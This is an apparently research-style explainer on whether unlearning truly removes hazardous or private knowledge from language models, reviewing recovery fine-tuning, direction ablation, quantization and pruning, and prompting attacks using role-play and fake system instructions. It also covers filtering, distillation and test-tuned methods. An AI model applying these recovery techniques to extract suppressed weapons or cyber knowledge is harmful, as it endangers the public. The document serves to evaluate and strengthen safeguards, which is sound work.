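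The researchers also tested whether reversing a small part of the change would bring the answers back. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the models' activations in a common direction. When they removed this direction from models treated with CUT (the early version of RMU) or K-FADE, another unlearning method, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

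These models had started below 50%, so they were probably not among the 14 that still ranked the right answer first on most questions. If so, the ranking test failed to detect much of their knowledge, and we can't assume the other nine models lost theirs. As with RMU, removing the same direction for every question can't supply the correct answer to each one.

In several other models, the researchers restored only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. This is weaker evidence that the unlearned model had kept the facts, because the restored neurons came from the original model and could have brought some information with them. But if a few dozen neurons can bring back answers to many unrelated questions, they are more likely to have been blocking those answers than storing them all. Restoring the same number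 of random neurons would be a useful control.

The two forms of suppression may also help explain why different models respond to different recovery data. If the neurons that push answers down are active on all text, training on ordinary text can correct them. This fits the finding that general instructions, or even school mathematics, can bring back facts after gradient difference or NPO. If suppression depends on a trigger, the recovery text should have to activate that trigger, which fits the failure of Wikipedia text to bring back facts after methods similar to RMU.

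The earlier result on school mathematics does not fit this account. That training also restored most of an RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology, although mathematics problems should not trigger noise meant for biology. Perhaps the trigger was so fragile that unrelated changes to the weights broke it, though Kodama and colleagues found this unlikely in their small networks. Or the noise may have slightly affected mathematics too. Measuring the noise during the mathematics training could show which explanation is right.

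### Why removing a fact is harder than suppressing it

A fact in a language model doesn't seem to sit in one place that an unlearning method could delete. In the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons to find which ones a model needed to answer simple questions. According to 新智元, the model needed between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested.

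The same neurons can also support very different facts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron helps produce the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An unlearning method that disabled this neuron to remove knowledge of the program would also weaken the answer about the Gospel. Training on a retain set penalizes this damage. Leaving such neurons unchanged and adding something that takes effect only on cybersecurity text is probably easier.

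Interfering with a fact's neurons can also leave related knowledge in place. When the researchers did this for the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model's answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. The model had apparently kept enough information about the novel to make a plausible guess. In a multiple-choice test, such knowledge could help a model rule out some wrong options even without the fact itself. Wrong options that fit the same description, such as other Latin American novelists, would reduce this advantage.

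## What it means when the facts do not come back

If facts return after a recovery run that could not have taught them, they must still have been in the model's weights. If they don't return, unlearning may have removed them, but there are at least four other explanations. The run may have been too weak, the unlearning method may have made the model hard to fine-tune, the model may be too damaged to answer any question, or the method may have suppressed each fact separately.

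A positive result, in which the facts come back, is stronger evidence than a negative one because testers can measure the test's false positive rate but not its false negative rate. They measure false positives by running the test on a model never trained on the facts. They have no comparison model that would give the false negative rate, because nobody can list every way a method might suppress a fact.

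Suppose a tester initially sees a 20% chance that a method removed the facts, and the test wrongly reports recovery in 1% of cases of real removal. If m is the chance that the test misses suppressed facts, then

P(removed | no recovery) = (0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × m)

If the test misses suppression 30% of the time, a negative result raises the probability of removal from 20% to only 45%. If it misses suppression 5% of the time, the probability rises to 83%. A positive result is far more decisive, because even with the weaker test it would lower the probability of removal to less than half a percent. A negative result therefore becomes convincing only as the tester rules out the other explanations.

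### A run that was too weak

Too little training is the easiest explanation to check. The loss on the recovery set should fall clearly during training, and the model should answer the questions it trained on. A probe score that is still rising at the last measurement also suggests that training stopped too early.

Ataee and Triantafillou deliberately kept the recovery run modest in their study of WMDP. They trained each unlearned model on 50 documents from the forget set for five epochs, or about 63 updates, at a single learning rate. They expect a stronger run to recover more from every model, so they use the results to compare methods, not to measure how much knowledge is left. A low score after such a modest run is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

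The best safeguard is still to try the same settings on a model that is known to hide facts.

### A model that resists fine-tuning

Some methods are designed to make fine-tuning difficult. RepNoise, for example, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material so that nobody can easily train the model to use it again.

Deeb and Roger tried RTT on a model that RepNoise's developers had given them. They split the data used for RepNoise into subsets that shared little information, trained on some and tested on the rest. They searched through more learning rates and training lengths than for the other unlearning methods. The best runs matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model. RepNoise had reduced the number of settings that worked, but fine-tuning could still recover the knowledge.

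They did not test TAR themselves, as its developers had already found it vulnerable to methods like LoRA. From these two cases, they conclude that a wide enough search would still expose knowledge in models with such defences. That is a reasonable expectation, but one experiment and one published weakness can't show that it holds for every future method.

To tell resistance to training from a run that was too weak, the tester can train the original model with the same settings. If the original learns the recovery set easily and the unlearned model doesn't, the settings are strong enough and something in the unlearned model is hindering training. The tester can also train both models on invented facts about the forgotten subject. Neither model has seen these facts, so slower learning in the unlearned model would point to an obstacle to training rather than missing knowledge.

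### A model too damaged to answer

A badly damaged model can get a perfect score for forgetting. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) describes an example from a team at Hefei University of Technology. After treatment with an existing unlearning method, a model that handles images and text repeated a single word when asked which city a person lived in, and gave the same word when asked about the colour of a person's hair in a photograph. It revealed nothing private, but it could no longer answer a question that only required looking at a picture.

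Recovery runs have the same problem, because a collapsed model may not recover anything. Ataee and Triantafillou's results for Llama-3.1-8B show how easy it is to mistake this for resistance to recovery. The original model scored 57.0% on the WMDP questions targeted for unlearning, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and 65.7% on general questions. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and Obliviate is another unlearning method.

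| Method | Forgotten questions before the run | Forgotten questions after the run | General questions before the run | General questions after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.4% | 56.8% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.3% | 56.5% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7% | 25.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |
| Gradient difference | 25.7% | 25.8% | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| Obliviate | 56.7% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66.7% |

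Recovery fine-tuning raised the RMU model's score by 27.4 percentage points and the Adaptive-RMU model's by 30.2. The other three models gained almost nothing. Obliviate had never lowered the score, so there was nothing to recover, and the two gradient methods had reduced the model to guessing on every subject. Ranking the methods by gain would therefore be misleading, because these three would look the most resistant.

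TRIAGE, the evaluation method that Ataee and Triantafillou propose, separates these cases by measuring how unlearning changed the model's sensitivity to different texts. For each weight i, it calculates how strongly the loss on a collection of texts C reacts to small changes in that weight:

F_i(C) = average over texts in C of (∂L/∂θ_i)²

It then compares these values before and after unlearning:

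Shift(C) = ‖F_before(C) − F_after(C)‖ / ‖F_before(C)‖

The calculation uses three kinds of text: the forgotten material, related material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. If all three shifts are below 1.5%, unlearning hardly changed the model. Otherwise, TRIAGE divides the shift on general text by the larger of the other two. It classifies the model as broadly damaged if this ratio is at least 0.75 and the shift on general text is more than 1%.

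For RMU, the shift was 7.05% on the forgotten material and 0.24% on general text, a ratio of 0.03. For gradient ascent, the largest shift was 15.26%, on general text, and the ratio was 2.2. Obliviate's shifts were all below 1%. The cut-off of 0.75 is based on a gap in the same results it is used to classify, so it may not suit other models.

In this comparison, general accuracy scores would have identified the collapsed models just as well, and they are much easier to obtain. TRIAGE mainly adds information about models that still perform normally. Among the eight models without broad damage, those with a larger internal shift on the forgotten material tended to recover more. A large internal change is therefore not evidence that a method has removed the knowledge.

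A collapse in general ability doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, either. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent also reduced general accuracy to near chance, but the same recovery run raised accuracy on the forgotten questions by 16.5 points, more than half of the drop from unlearning. A tester can first try to repair a collapsed model by training it on general instructions and texts. If its general ability doesn't return, the test is inconclusive.

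### Facts suppressed one by one

RTT can miss a fact that has a penalty of its own, because training on other facts may leave that penalty in place.

To examine this risk, Deeb and Roger trained only the first half of a model's layers on the invented birthdays, until the model answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, so unlearning could stop the birthdays from reaching the output but could not erase them.

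To make the suppression selective, they used other people's random birthdays as the retain set. The model could not score well by refusing to give any birthdays, because it still had to give these correctly.

This was hard to achieve. Deeb and Roger had to search extensively for settings, and even the final ones worked only in some runs. In the best outcome, the model answered 35% of the questions about forgotten birthdays and 82% of those about retained ones. RTT then quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, without repeated attempts. This is about the level of the retained birthdays, so RTT seems to have undone most of the selective suppression.

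The result is reassuring because it shows that RTT can work even when suppression depends on the person. But the same mechanism may have suppressed all of the forgotten birthdays, since the suppression came from one training run that changed only the second half of the network. Deeb and Roger warn that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, such as a separate layer, RTT might fail even though the information was still there. Their stress test doesn't cover that case. They also say it is unclear how well the result applies to more natural examples of hidden knowledge.

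In the earlier model of a choice between two towns, Brask and Tolmen, the stored fact adds 4 to the score of the right answer and unlearning subtracts 6. Suppose part of the 6 is a penalty shared by all the facts, the rest applies only to Varnholt, and the recovery run removes only the shared part.

| Shared penalty | Varnholt's own penalty | Probability of "Brask" before the run | Probability after the run |
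|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The model stores the fact equally well in all four cases. A recovery run therefore measures both how much knowledge is left and how much of the suppression the facts share.

One sign of separate suppression is accuracy that stays well below chance, as in the last two rows. Another is that the facts in the recovery set return much sooner than a never-trained model learns them, while accuracy on the probes stays at chance. Separate suppression is still possible if neither sign appears.

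### What removal would look like

No test result is unique to real removal. The closest evidence is an unlearned model that matches a model never trained on the facts in every respect, including its probe scores after each run and how fast it learns the recovery set. The unlearned model should also keep its general abilities, and the same runs should recover the facts from a model known to hide them.

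Even then, the tester should report how much surviving knowledge the test could have overlooked. With open questions that nobody could answer by luck, this is easy to calculate. If the model answers none of n questions correctly, the 95% upper limit on the share of such facts that it can give after the run is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. With 157 questions, the limit is 1.9%. Four-option questions give a much looser limit, because a few recovered facts are hard to tell from lucky guesses. In both cases, the limit applies only to facts that this kind of run can recover. It doesn't cover facts that the run left suppressed.

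### Asking in different ways

Other checks can find knowledge that a recovery run misses, because they fail for different reasons. Asking strategic questions, for example, doesn't change the weights, so resistance to fine-tuning can't affect the results and the test can't damage the model further. The questions can also target one fact at a time.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's invented authors. They then made it forget two of them with each of four methods: NPO, RMU, SimNPO and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The four resulting models scored between 0.77 and 1.00 on a standard measure of how closely an unlearned model resembles one trained without those two authors, where 1 is best.

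A second language model then wrote prompts to extract the 40 forgotten answers and revised the prompts that failed. It used eight approaches, such as role-play, claims of authority and fake system instructions. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Without unlearning | 87.5% |
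| RMU | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 74.7% |
| NPO | 72.8% |

These figures suggest that little of the knowledge was unrecoverable, but they probably overstate how much was recovered. Gupta and colleagues had a person check ten responses, and the person agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had marked a false answer as correct. One response described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, but in TOFU they are a florist and a game developer.

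The prompting test also did not include a never-trained model for comparison, so nobody knows how often a model without the facts would have passed. If such a model passed 30% of the time, the corrected recovery rate for NPO would be 74%, but if it passed 70% of the time, the rate would be 16%. In the study's main example, the SimNPO model correctly said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but a model without the facts could guess this from the surname.

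Success also depended on the form of the question. For NPO, the success rate ranged from 47.5% with multiple-choice prompts to 87.5% with fake system instructions. When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages without adding any tricks, only 2.95% of the responses counted as leaks. They used a different measure for this test and reported no result for the original model, which may have been unable to answer in some of the languages. A tester who tried only translations would have had little reason to suspect that the facts were still there.

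Simple changes to a question can bring back answers that a model seemed to have unlearned. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) removed one word at a time from each question to find which words had most helped the original model answer correctly. They then added a sentence telling the unlearned model to focus on those words. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered about half of the lost answers about news articles and almost a third of those about the Harry Potter books. Because they tried several combinations of words for each question, a fair comparison would give a never-trained model the same number of attempts.

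*Do LLMs Really Forget?* found that a model can use related knowledge to infer a fact that unlearning seemed to have erased. For example, a model that no longer names Varnholt's home town might still correctly name the river it is on and the city next to it. Asking only for the town's name would miss this related knowledge, even after a recovery run.

Letting the model reason before it answers also helps. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, reports on a study of models that had not undergone unlearning. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. A probe that demands an immediate answer can therefore miss facts in any model, and a fair comparison gives the original model the same time to reason as the unlearned one.

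A check can also be so powerful that it produces answers the model does not know. In a soft token attack, the attacker replaces some of the words in a prompt with optimized vectors. According to *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), such attacks can make a model produce any information at all. A successful attack then shows only that the attacker found vectors that produce the answer. To reveal this problem, any check that searches for the right answer also needs to be run on a model that was never trained on the facts.

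### Comparing the probabilities of answers

A model may still give a suppressed answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, even though it never writes that answer. This was true of many of the models in the Anthropic study that 新智元 covered. Measuring these probabilities requires no training or clever prompts.

If unlearning suppresses each fact with its own penalty, a recovery run may not bring back a fact that the model still holds. Ranking the model's possible answers can reveal such a fact, but only if the penalty is too small to push the right answer below the others. The ranking also needs to be compared with that of a model never trained on the facts.

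### Compressing the model

Developers often compress a model to save memory. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values so that it can be stored in fewer bits, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Either method can accidentally undo unlearning.

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. If the allowed values are 0.02 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.101 to 0.104, both numbers round to 0.10 and the change is erased. Unlearning often moves weights only slightly, so rounding can cancel many of its changes.

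In 2024, researchers found that rounding the weights of unlearned models to 4 bits restored much of the forgotten knowledge. Another researcher later repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TOFU and added pruning. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer to questions about the forgotten authors, which was 0.992 in the original model and 0.104 in a model trained without data on those authors.

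| Version of the model | Gradient difference | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.067 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 0.033 | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.672 | 0.210 | 0.649 |
| Smallest 10% of weights set to zero | 0.187 | 0.112 | 0.124 |
| Smallest 20% set to zero | 0.979 | 0.333 | 0.963 |
| Smallest 30% set to zero | 0.938 | 0.935 | 0.940 |

Compressing a model by rounding or pruning its weights uses no text, so it can't teach the model anything about an invented author, and it avoids the leakage that complicates recovery runs. It also involves no training, so there is no learning rate to choose and nothing for a defence against fine-tuning to block. Because compression acts on the whole network at once, it might even undo suppression that is different for every fact, as long as the weight changes behind the suppression are small enough to round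 away or lie in the weights that pruning removes.

If compression does not bring the facts back, that again proves little. SimNPO moved the weights about twice as far as gradient difference did, and much more of its unlearning survived rounding to 4 bits. But pruning 30% of the weights then brought nearly everything back, so a tester should try several kinds and degrees of compression. Very strong compression damages any model, so the tester should also measure general performance. Developers have a practical reason to run this check too, since the compressed version may be the one people use.

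### Does safety require removal?

One objection to this testing is that safety does not require removal. If a model never reveals dangerous knowledge in practice, it may not matter that the knowledge is still in the weights, so making it hard enough to reach might be enough. Deeb and Roger accept that, in principle, a model could resist jailbreaks without losing any information.

They answer that nobody can easily tell how hard the information is to reach. Testers can try only some of the possible attacks and have tended to overestimate how well models resist the rest. If the knowledge is no longer in the weights, the number of untried attacks doesn't matter. They therefore expect removal to offer better guarantees, but leave open that future research may find a less demanding goal that is safe enough.

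This answer is strongest for models with public weights, because an attacker can fine-tune, compress or edit the model without limit and the developer can't withdraw it. The answer is weaker for a model that people can use only through a company's service, where the company can monitor requests and prevent fine-tuning. Suppression may be an adequate safeguard there as long as the company keeps control of the weights. It may not satisfy someone who has asked for their personal data to be deleted, because the company still has the data.

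Unlearning methods still need demanding tests when developers accept suppression as the goal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against an attacker who has the weights and adapts to the unlearning method. Deeb and Roger recommend that developers state whether a method aims to remove information or to make it harder to access. If the aim is removal, a single well-controlled recovery is enough to show that the method has failed. If the aim is to make access harder, the developer should report the successful attack that needed the fewest resources, since the difficulty of recovery is what protects users.

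### From results to conclusions

The following table assumes that the recovery set has passed the leakage checks and that every comparison model has gone through the same runs.

| Result | Conclusion the tester may draw |
|---|---|
| The unlearned model clearly outscores the never-trained model after the run | The weights still held information about the facts |
| The unlearned and never-trained models improve equally | The run taught something or improved test-taking, and it gives no evidence of surviving knowledge |
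| The unlearned model scores slightly above the never-trained model, by more than chance explains | Some information survived, but the method may have removed part of it or the run may have undone only part of the suppression |
| The score was already close to the original model's before the run | Unlearning did not work, so there was nothing to recover |
| Neither the original nor the unlearned model learns the recovery set | The run was too weak, and the test is inconclusive |
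| The original learns the recovery set but the unlearned model doesn't | The unlearned model resists training or is damaged, and the test is inconclusive |
| Nothing comes back and general accuracy is near chance | The model is too damaged to test |
| Nothing comes back after fine-tuning, but another check finds the facts and a never-trained model fails that check | The facts are still in the weights, and the recovery run did not undo their suppression |
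| Nothing comes back in a wide search, the model works normally, the same runs expose a model known to hide facts, and the other checks also find nothing | The results are consistent with removal, up to the stated limit, but suppression of a kind that these tests can't detect remains possible |

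## Unlearning methods and training choices that resist recovery

Some models pass recovery tests, so failing one can help distinguish suppression from removal. The clearest examples are models that never learned the facts because their developers removed the relevant documents before training. Several methods that edit a trained model also resist recovery, though their results are harder to interpret.

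### Models that never read the documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some models, they first used a list of key terms to filter documents related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. The models trained on filtered data kept their general abilities but scored at chance on WMDP's biology questions when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

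One of the experiments came close to a recovery test. The researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of text about the forgotten subject. The filtered models' scores did not rise. But models that had learned the subject and then gone through circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts activations on hazardous text, quickly regained the knowledge. Since both groups were fine-tuned on the same data, the difference must come from what their weights already contained.

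O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on the missing subject itself, using the WMDP biology forget set for up to 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Because this data can teach the answers, the test measures how much training the models need to learn the subject, not whether they had hidden knowledge of it. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a similar result for filtering that removes single tokens instead of whole documents. Its filtered models were ten times as robust to such training as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

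The cost is still low in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the runs in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50.

These models are mainly useful to testers as a comparison. O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered versions, so a tester can apply unlearning to the unfiltered model, then run the same recovery fine-tuning on both. For facts normally learned in pretraining, the filtered model is close to one that was never trained on them, which testers don't have for models such as Llama 3.

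The filtered model still has to go through the run, because its score can rise for other reasons. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, the models often did better on the WMDP questions. They suspect that the biology vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the questions. The original biology test does contain such clues, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

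A filter can also miss knowledge that a model can infer from related data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that some excluded knowledge returned quickly in models trained on genomes, for instance when a model could generalize between species of the same genus. Simple linear probes could find some of the relevant information in the models before recovery training.

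### Catching up by learning something new

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested training-data filtering in protein language models. These models read sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to fill in hidden ones. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins.

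The researchers then trained the filtered models on the viral families excluded from pretraining and tested them on other viral sequences. At every size, the filtered models caught up with the unfiltered ones. The 650-million-weight model needed 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs of computing (one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). The largest model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, which cost $47 to $79. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) therefore describes filtering as effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

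This shows that filtering is a weak barrier against someone who has the missing data, but not that the filtered models had hidden knowledge of viral proteins. The strictest filter had removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, so there was little or nothing to recover. Proteins in one family descend from a common ancestor and have similar sequences, so training on some of them teaches a model to predict others.

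A probe set of independent facts, as in RTT, would distinguish between the two explanations. After the recovery run, a filtered model would still do no better than guessing on the probe facts, while a model that had only suppressed them could answer many correctly.

For proteins, the nearest equivalent of a probe set is a whole family that the tester leaves out of the recovery run. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering out some families had little effect on a model's predictions for the rest, so learning about one family seems to help little with another. In one experiment they left out Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, and the models caught up on the remaining families with about the same amount of training. The Retroviridae score after that run would be comparable to a probe score, and a filtered model should still do badly on it.

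Another of their experiments shows that a comparison can mislead if only one model gets the extra training. They fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved too, and their rank correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The gap to the unfiltered model had been about 0.116, and this gain would close 63% of it if the unfiltered model got no extra training. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the gap shrank by only about a fifth.

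### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

Training a new model on filtered data is expensive, but making an existing model behave like a filtered one does not achieve the same result. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same word probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages, until their probabilities almost matched.

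When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Results were similar when the forgotten skills were multiplication and division. The recovery data taught the forgotten skill directly, so the evidence is the difference in learning speed between models that had behaved almost identically.

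Lee and colleagues' method therefore moves the wanted behaviour into new weights. A developer first applies a standard unlearning method, then distils the unlearned model into a new network. The new network starts from random weights, so it can acquire the forgotten knowledge only if the unlearned model's outputs reveal it. In some experiments, the distilled models relearned the forgotten skill almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

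The result depends on the model that the new network imitates. After unlearning with RMU, the model scored 62% on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep, and 6.8% on multiplication and division. A method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible gave 80% and 1.3%, and the network distilled from that model resisted relearning better. Distillation could also pass on facts that an unlearned model never states. If the model still gives "Brask" a higher probability than other towns as Ilse Varnholt's home, the new network may learn to do the same.

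To save computing, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is a set of random weights, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the unlearned model the noise replaces. With α at 0, the model is unchanged, and with α and β both at 1, its weights are completely random. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α makes the model more resistant to relearning but requires longer distillation. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as much as one trained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute.

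The benefit was less clear on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version, with α at 0.25, to Gemma-2-2B and tested it with seven kinds of recovery run. The method made the model more resistant to recovery but lowered its MMLU score by almost 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

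### Moving the weights further from the original

Siddiqui and colleagues found that fine-tuning image classifiers on the retain set alone made them recognize forgotten pictures again, even though that set did not contain those pictures. To make unlearning more resistant to recovery, they proposed moving the weights a long way during unlearning. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so it might fail to undo such a large change.

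In August 2026, Chen and colleagues replied that distance alone is a poor guide, because random damage also moves the weights far from their original values. They argue that which weights change matters more. They call a weight forget-critical if the signals reaching it are stronger on forgotten text than on retained text. Their unlearning method, Forget-Retain Pruning, sets forget-critical weights to zero and can spare those that matter more for retained text.

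The table shows their averages for Llama-3.2-1B after it had unlearned 2, 10 or 20 TOFU authors. Selective pruning is an older method that removes whole neurons. The recovery run used the forget and retain sets together, so its training data included the tested answers. Extraction strength is again the measure of recovery.

| Method | Distance from original | General score after unlearning | Extraction strength before the run | Extraction strength after the run |
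|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | not given | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.742 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.331 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.486 | 0.124 | 0.237 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, sparing retained text | 81.4 | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.201 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, without sparing it | 111.5 | 0.384 | 0.055 | 0.104 |

NPO, selective pruning and the gentler version of Forget-Retain Pruning are the fairest to compare because they left models with almost the same general score. The gentler version changed the weights less than selective pruning did, yet its model recovered less of the unlearned knowledge. The harsher version's model was close to the retrained model after recovery fine-tuning, but it had lost about a third of its general performance during unlearning.

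Chen and colleagues also tested how well each measure predicted recovery across 30 models that still worked properly. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a higher value always went with less recovery. The correlation was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for their own score, which measures how strongly the changes favour forget-critical weights. Without the models treated with their own method, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74. However, the score mainly separates pruning from methods that change every weight slightly, and it is much less precise at ranking those methods against each other.

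Their explanation for the resistance also suggests a weakness in some recovery tests. Fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training text sends a signal through it. A change to weights that the retained text hardly uses will therefore survive training on that text, even if the fact is still stored elsewhere in the network. After Forget-Retain Pruning on Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 58.3% to 42.9%, and it was 41.7% after training on retained text. That training may never have reached the altered weights, so the lack of recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. The method also lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%.

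### Leaving the shared parts of the network alone

Besides selecting which weights to change, as pruning does, an unlearning method can be selective about what it changes in them. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, started from the observation that unlearning one fact damages similar facts. By their measure, ordinary unlearning of "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearns that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Recovery fine-tuning on other capitals could repair this shared damage and might also restore the fact about Paris.

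CIR removes the shared part before it changes any weights. The update to a layer depends on two lists of numbers: the activations that enter the layer, and the gradients, which show how its output should change. CIR finds the patterns that recur in these lists across many texts. These are the average and the main directions of variation around it, known as principal components. It then subtracts them:

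a_pure = a′ − Σᵢ (a′ · PCᵢ) · PCᵢ

Here a′ is the activation after CIR has removed its average part, and PCᵢ is the i-th principal component. For example, if a′ is (5, 1) and the only shared direction is (1, 0), removing that direction leaves (0, 1). CIR does the same to the gradients and calculates the update from what is left, which should be specific to the fact.

In the earlier model of a stored fact and a shared penalty, CIR is meant to weaken the fact itself without building up the penalty. If it works, there should be little penalty for a recovery run to undo.

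Sondej and Yang tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP questions. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%, so the retraining data was not meant to contain the tested facts. They stopped CIR once the model's loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%, but let it rise by 3% for the other methods. After retraining, the drop in accuracy from CIR was still 80 times as large as that from the best of the other methods on biology questions, and 30 times as large on cybersecurity questions.

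These ratios are large mainly because the other methods barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so an 80-fold difference means that the best alternative lowered it by at most 1.25 points. With a version of CIR that used no retain set, accuracy after the recovery run was still 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The biology test also used only about 22 questions, a fifth of the set of 112, so scores near chance have a margin of error of up to 18 points.

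Some of the remaining accuracy may come from guessing. Sondej and Yang looked at 21 cybersecurity questions on which the recovery run had raised accuracy. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of them, compared with 14% of seven other questions.

The researchers also found that early unlearning lasted better than late unlearning. In 50 runs with variants of CIR, drops in accuracy were generally permanent if they happened before loss on the retained text had risen by 0.1%, but later drops could be reversed. They suggest this explains why so much accuracy returned in Deeb and Roger's experiments, which allowed more damage, although Deeb and Roger's 5% limit was on accuracy, not loss.

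Low damage alone is not enough to prevent recovery, however. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, RMU left Llama-3.2-3B's general score intact, yet most of the forgotten answers came back. This doesn't refute Sondej and Yang, because a general score might miss damage as slight as 0.1% of the loss, but it shows that a model can appear intact and still retain much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

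A method that avoids shared changes might remove each fact or only suppress each one separately, and we can't tell which by training on other facts. A selective update can block one use of a fact and leave another. For example, one loss that Sondej and Yang tried stopped the model from producing answers but not from recognizing them among several options. They chose a different loss for CIR, which prevented both.

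Testing in other languages is another check, because a fact that survives in another language is still in the weights, even if no recovery run in English brings it back. By the same measure as before, ordinary unlearning of the English sentence about Paris affected the German version 54% as strongly, the Russian version 16% and the Portuguese version only 4%.

### Rewording the forget set

A developer can also reduce shared damage by changing the unlearning data instead of the update. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning a set of similar questions mainly suppressed their common wording, so they first paraphrased the questions in many different ways to keep the damage from concentrating on a single phrase. They report that this made the model forget faster, did less harm to its general performance, and reduced recovery when the model was fine-tuned on data that did not contain the tested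 facts.

Rewording protects most directly against recovery data made up of questions with the same wording about other people. A tester should therefore also use recovery questions that vary as much as the paraphrases. If the facts stay hidden only when the recovery set repeats the old wording, the method has changed how the facts are suppressed but has not removed them.

Sondej and Yang generated 20 paraphrased sentences for each of their questions but got better results with only three, probably because the first ones were of higher quality. They also kept the sentences short, because each unnecessary word is something else that unlearning can damage.

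### Methods tuned to the test

Once developers know which recovery run will be used to test their method, they can improve their result on it without removing any knowledge. The simplest way is to try many settings and keep the best. Suppose 20 versions of a method all have a true accuracy of 60% after recovery, and the developer measures each on a separate sample of 100 questions. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 51% by chance alone. Sondej and Yang limited this problem by holding back 80% of their questions while developing CIR, but they then chose the final unlearning rate for each method by accuracy after the recovery run.

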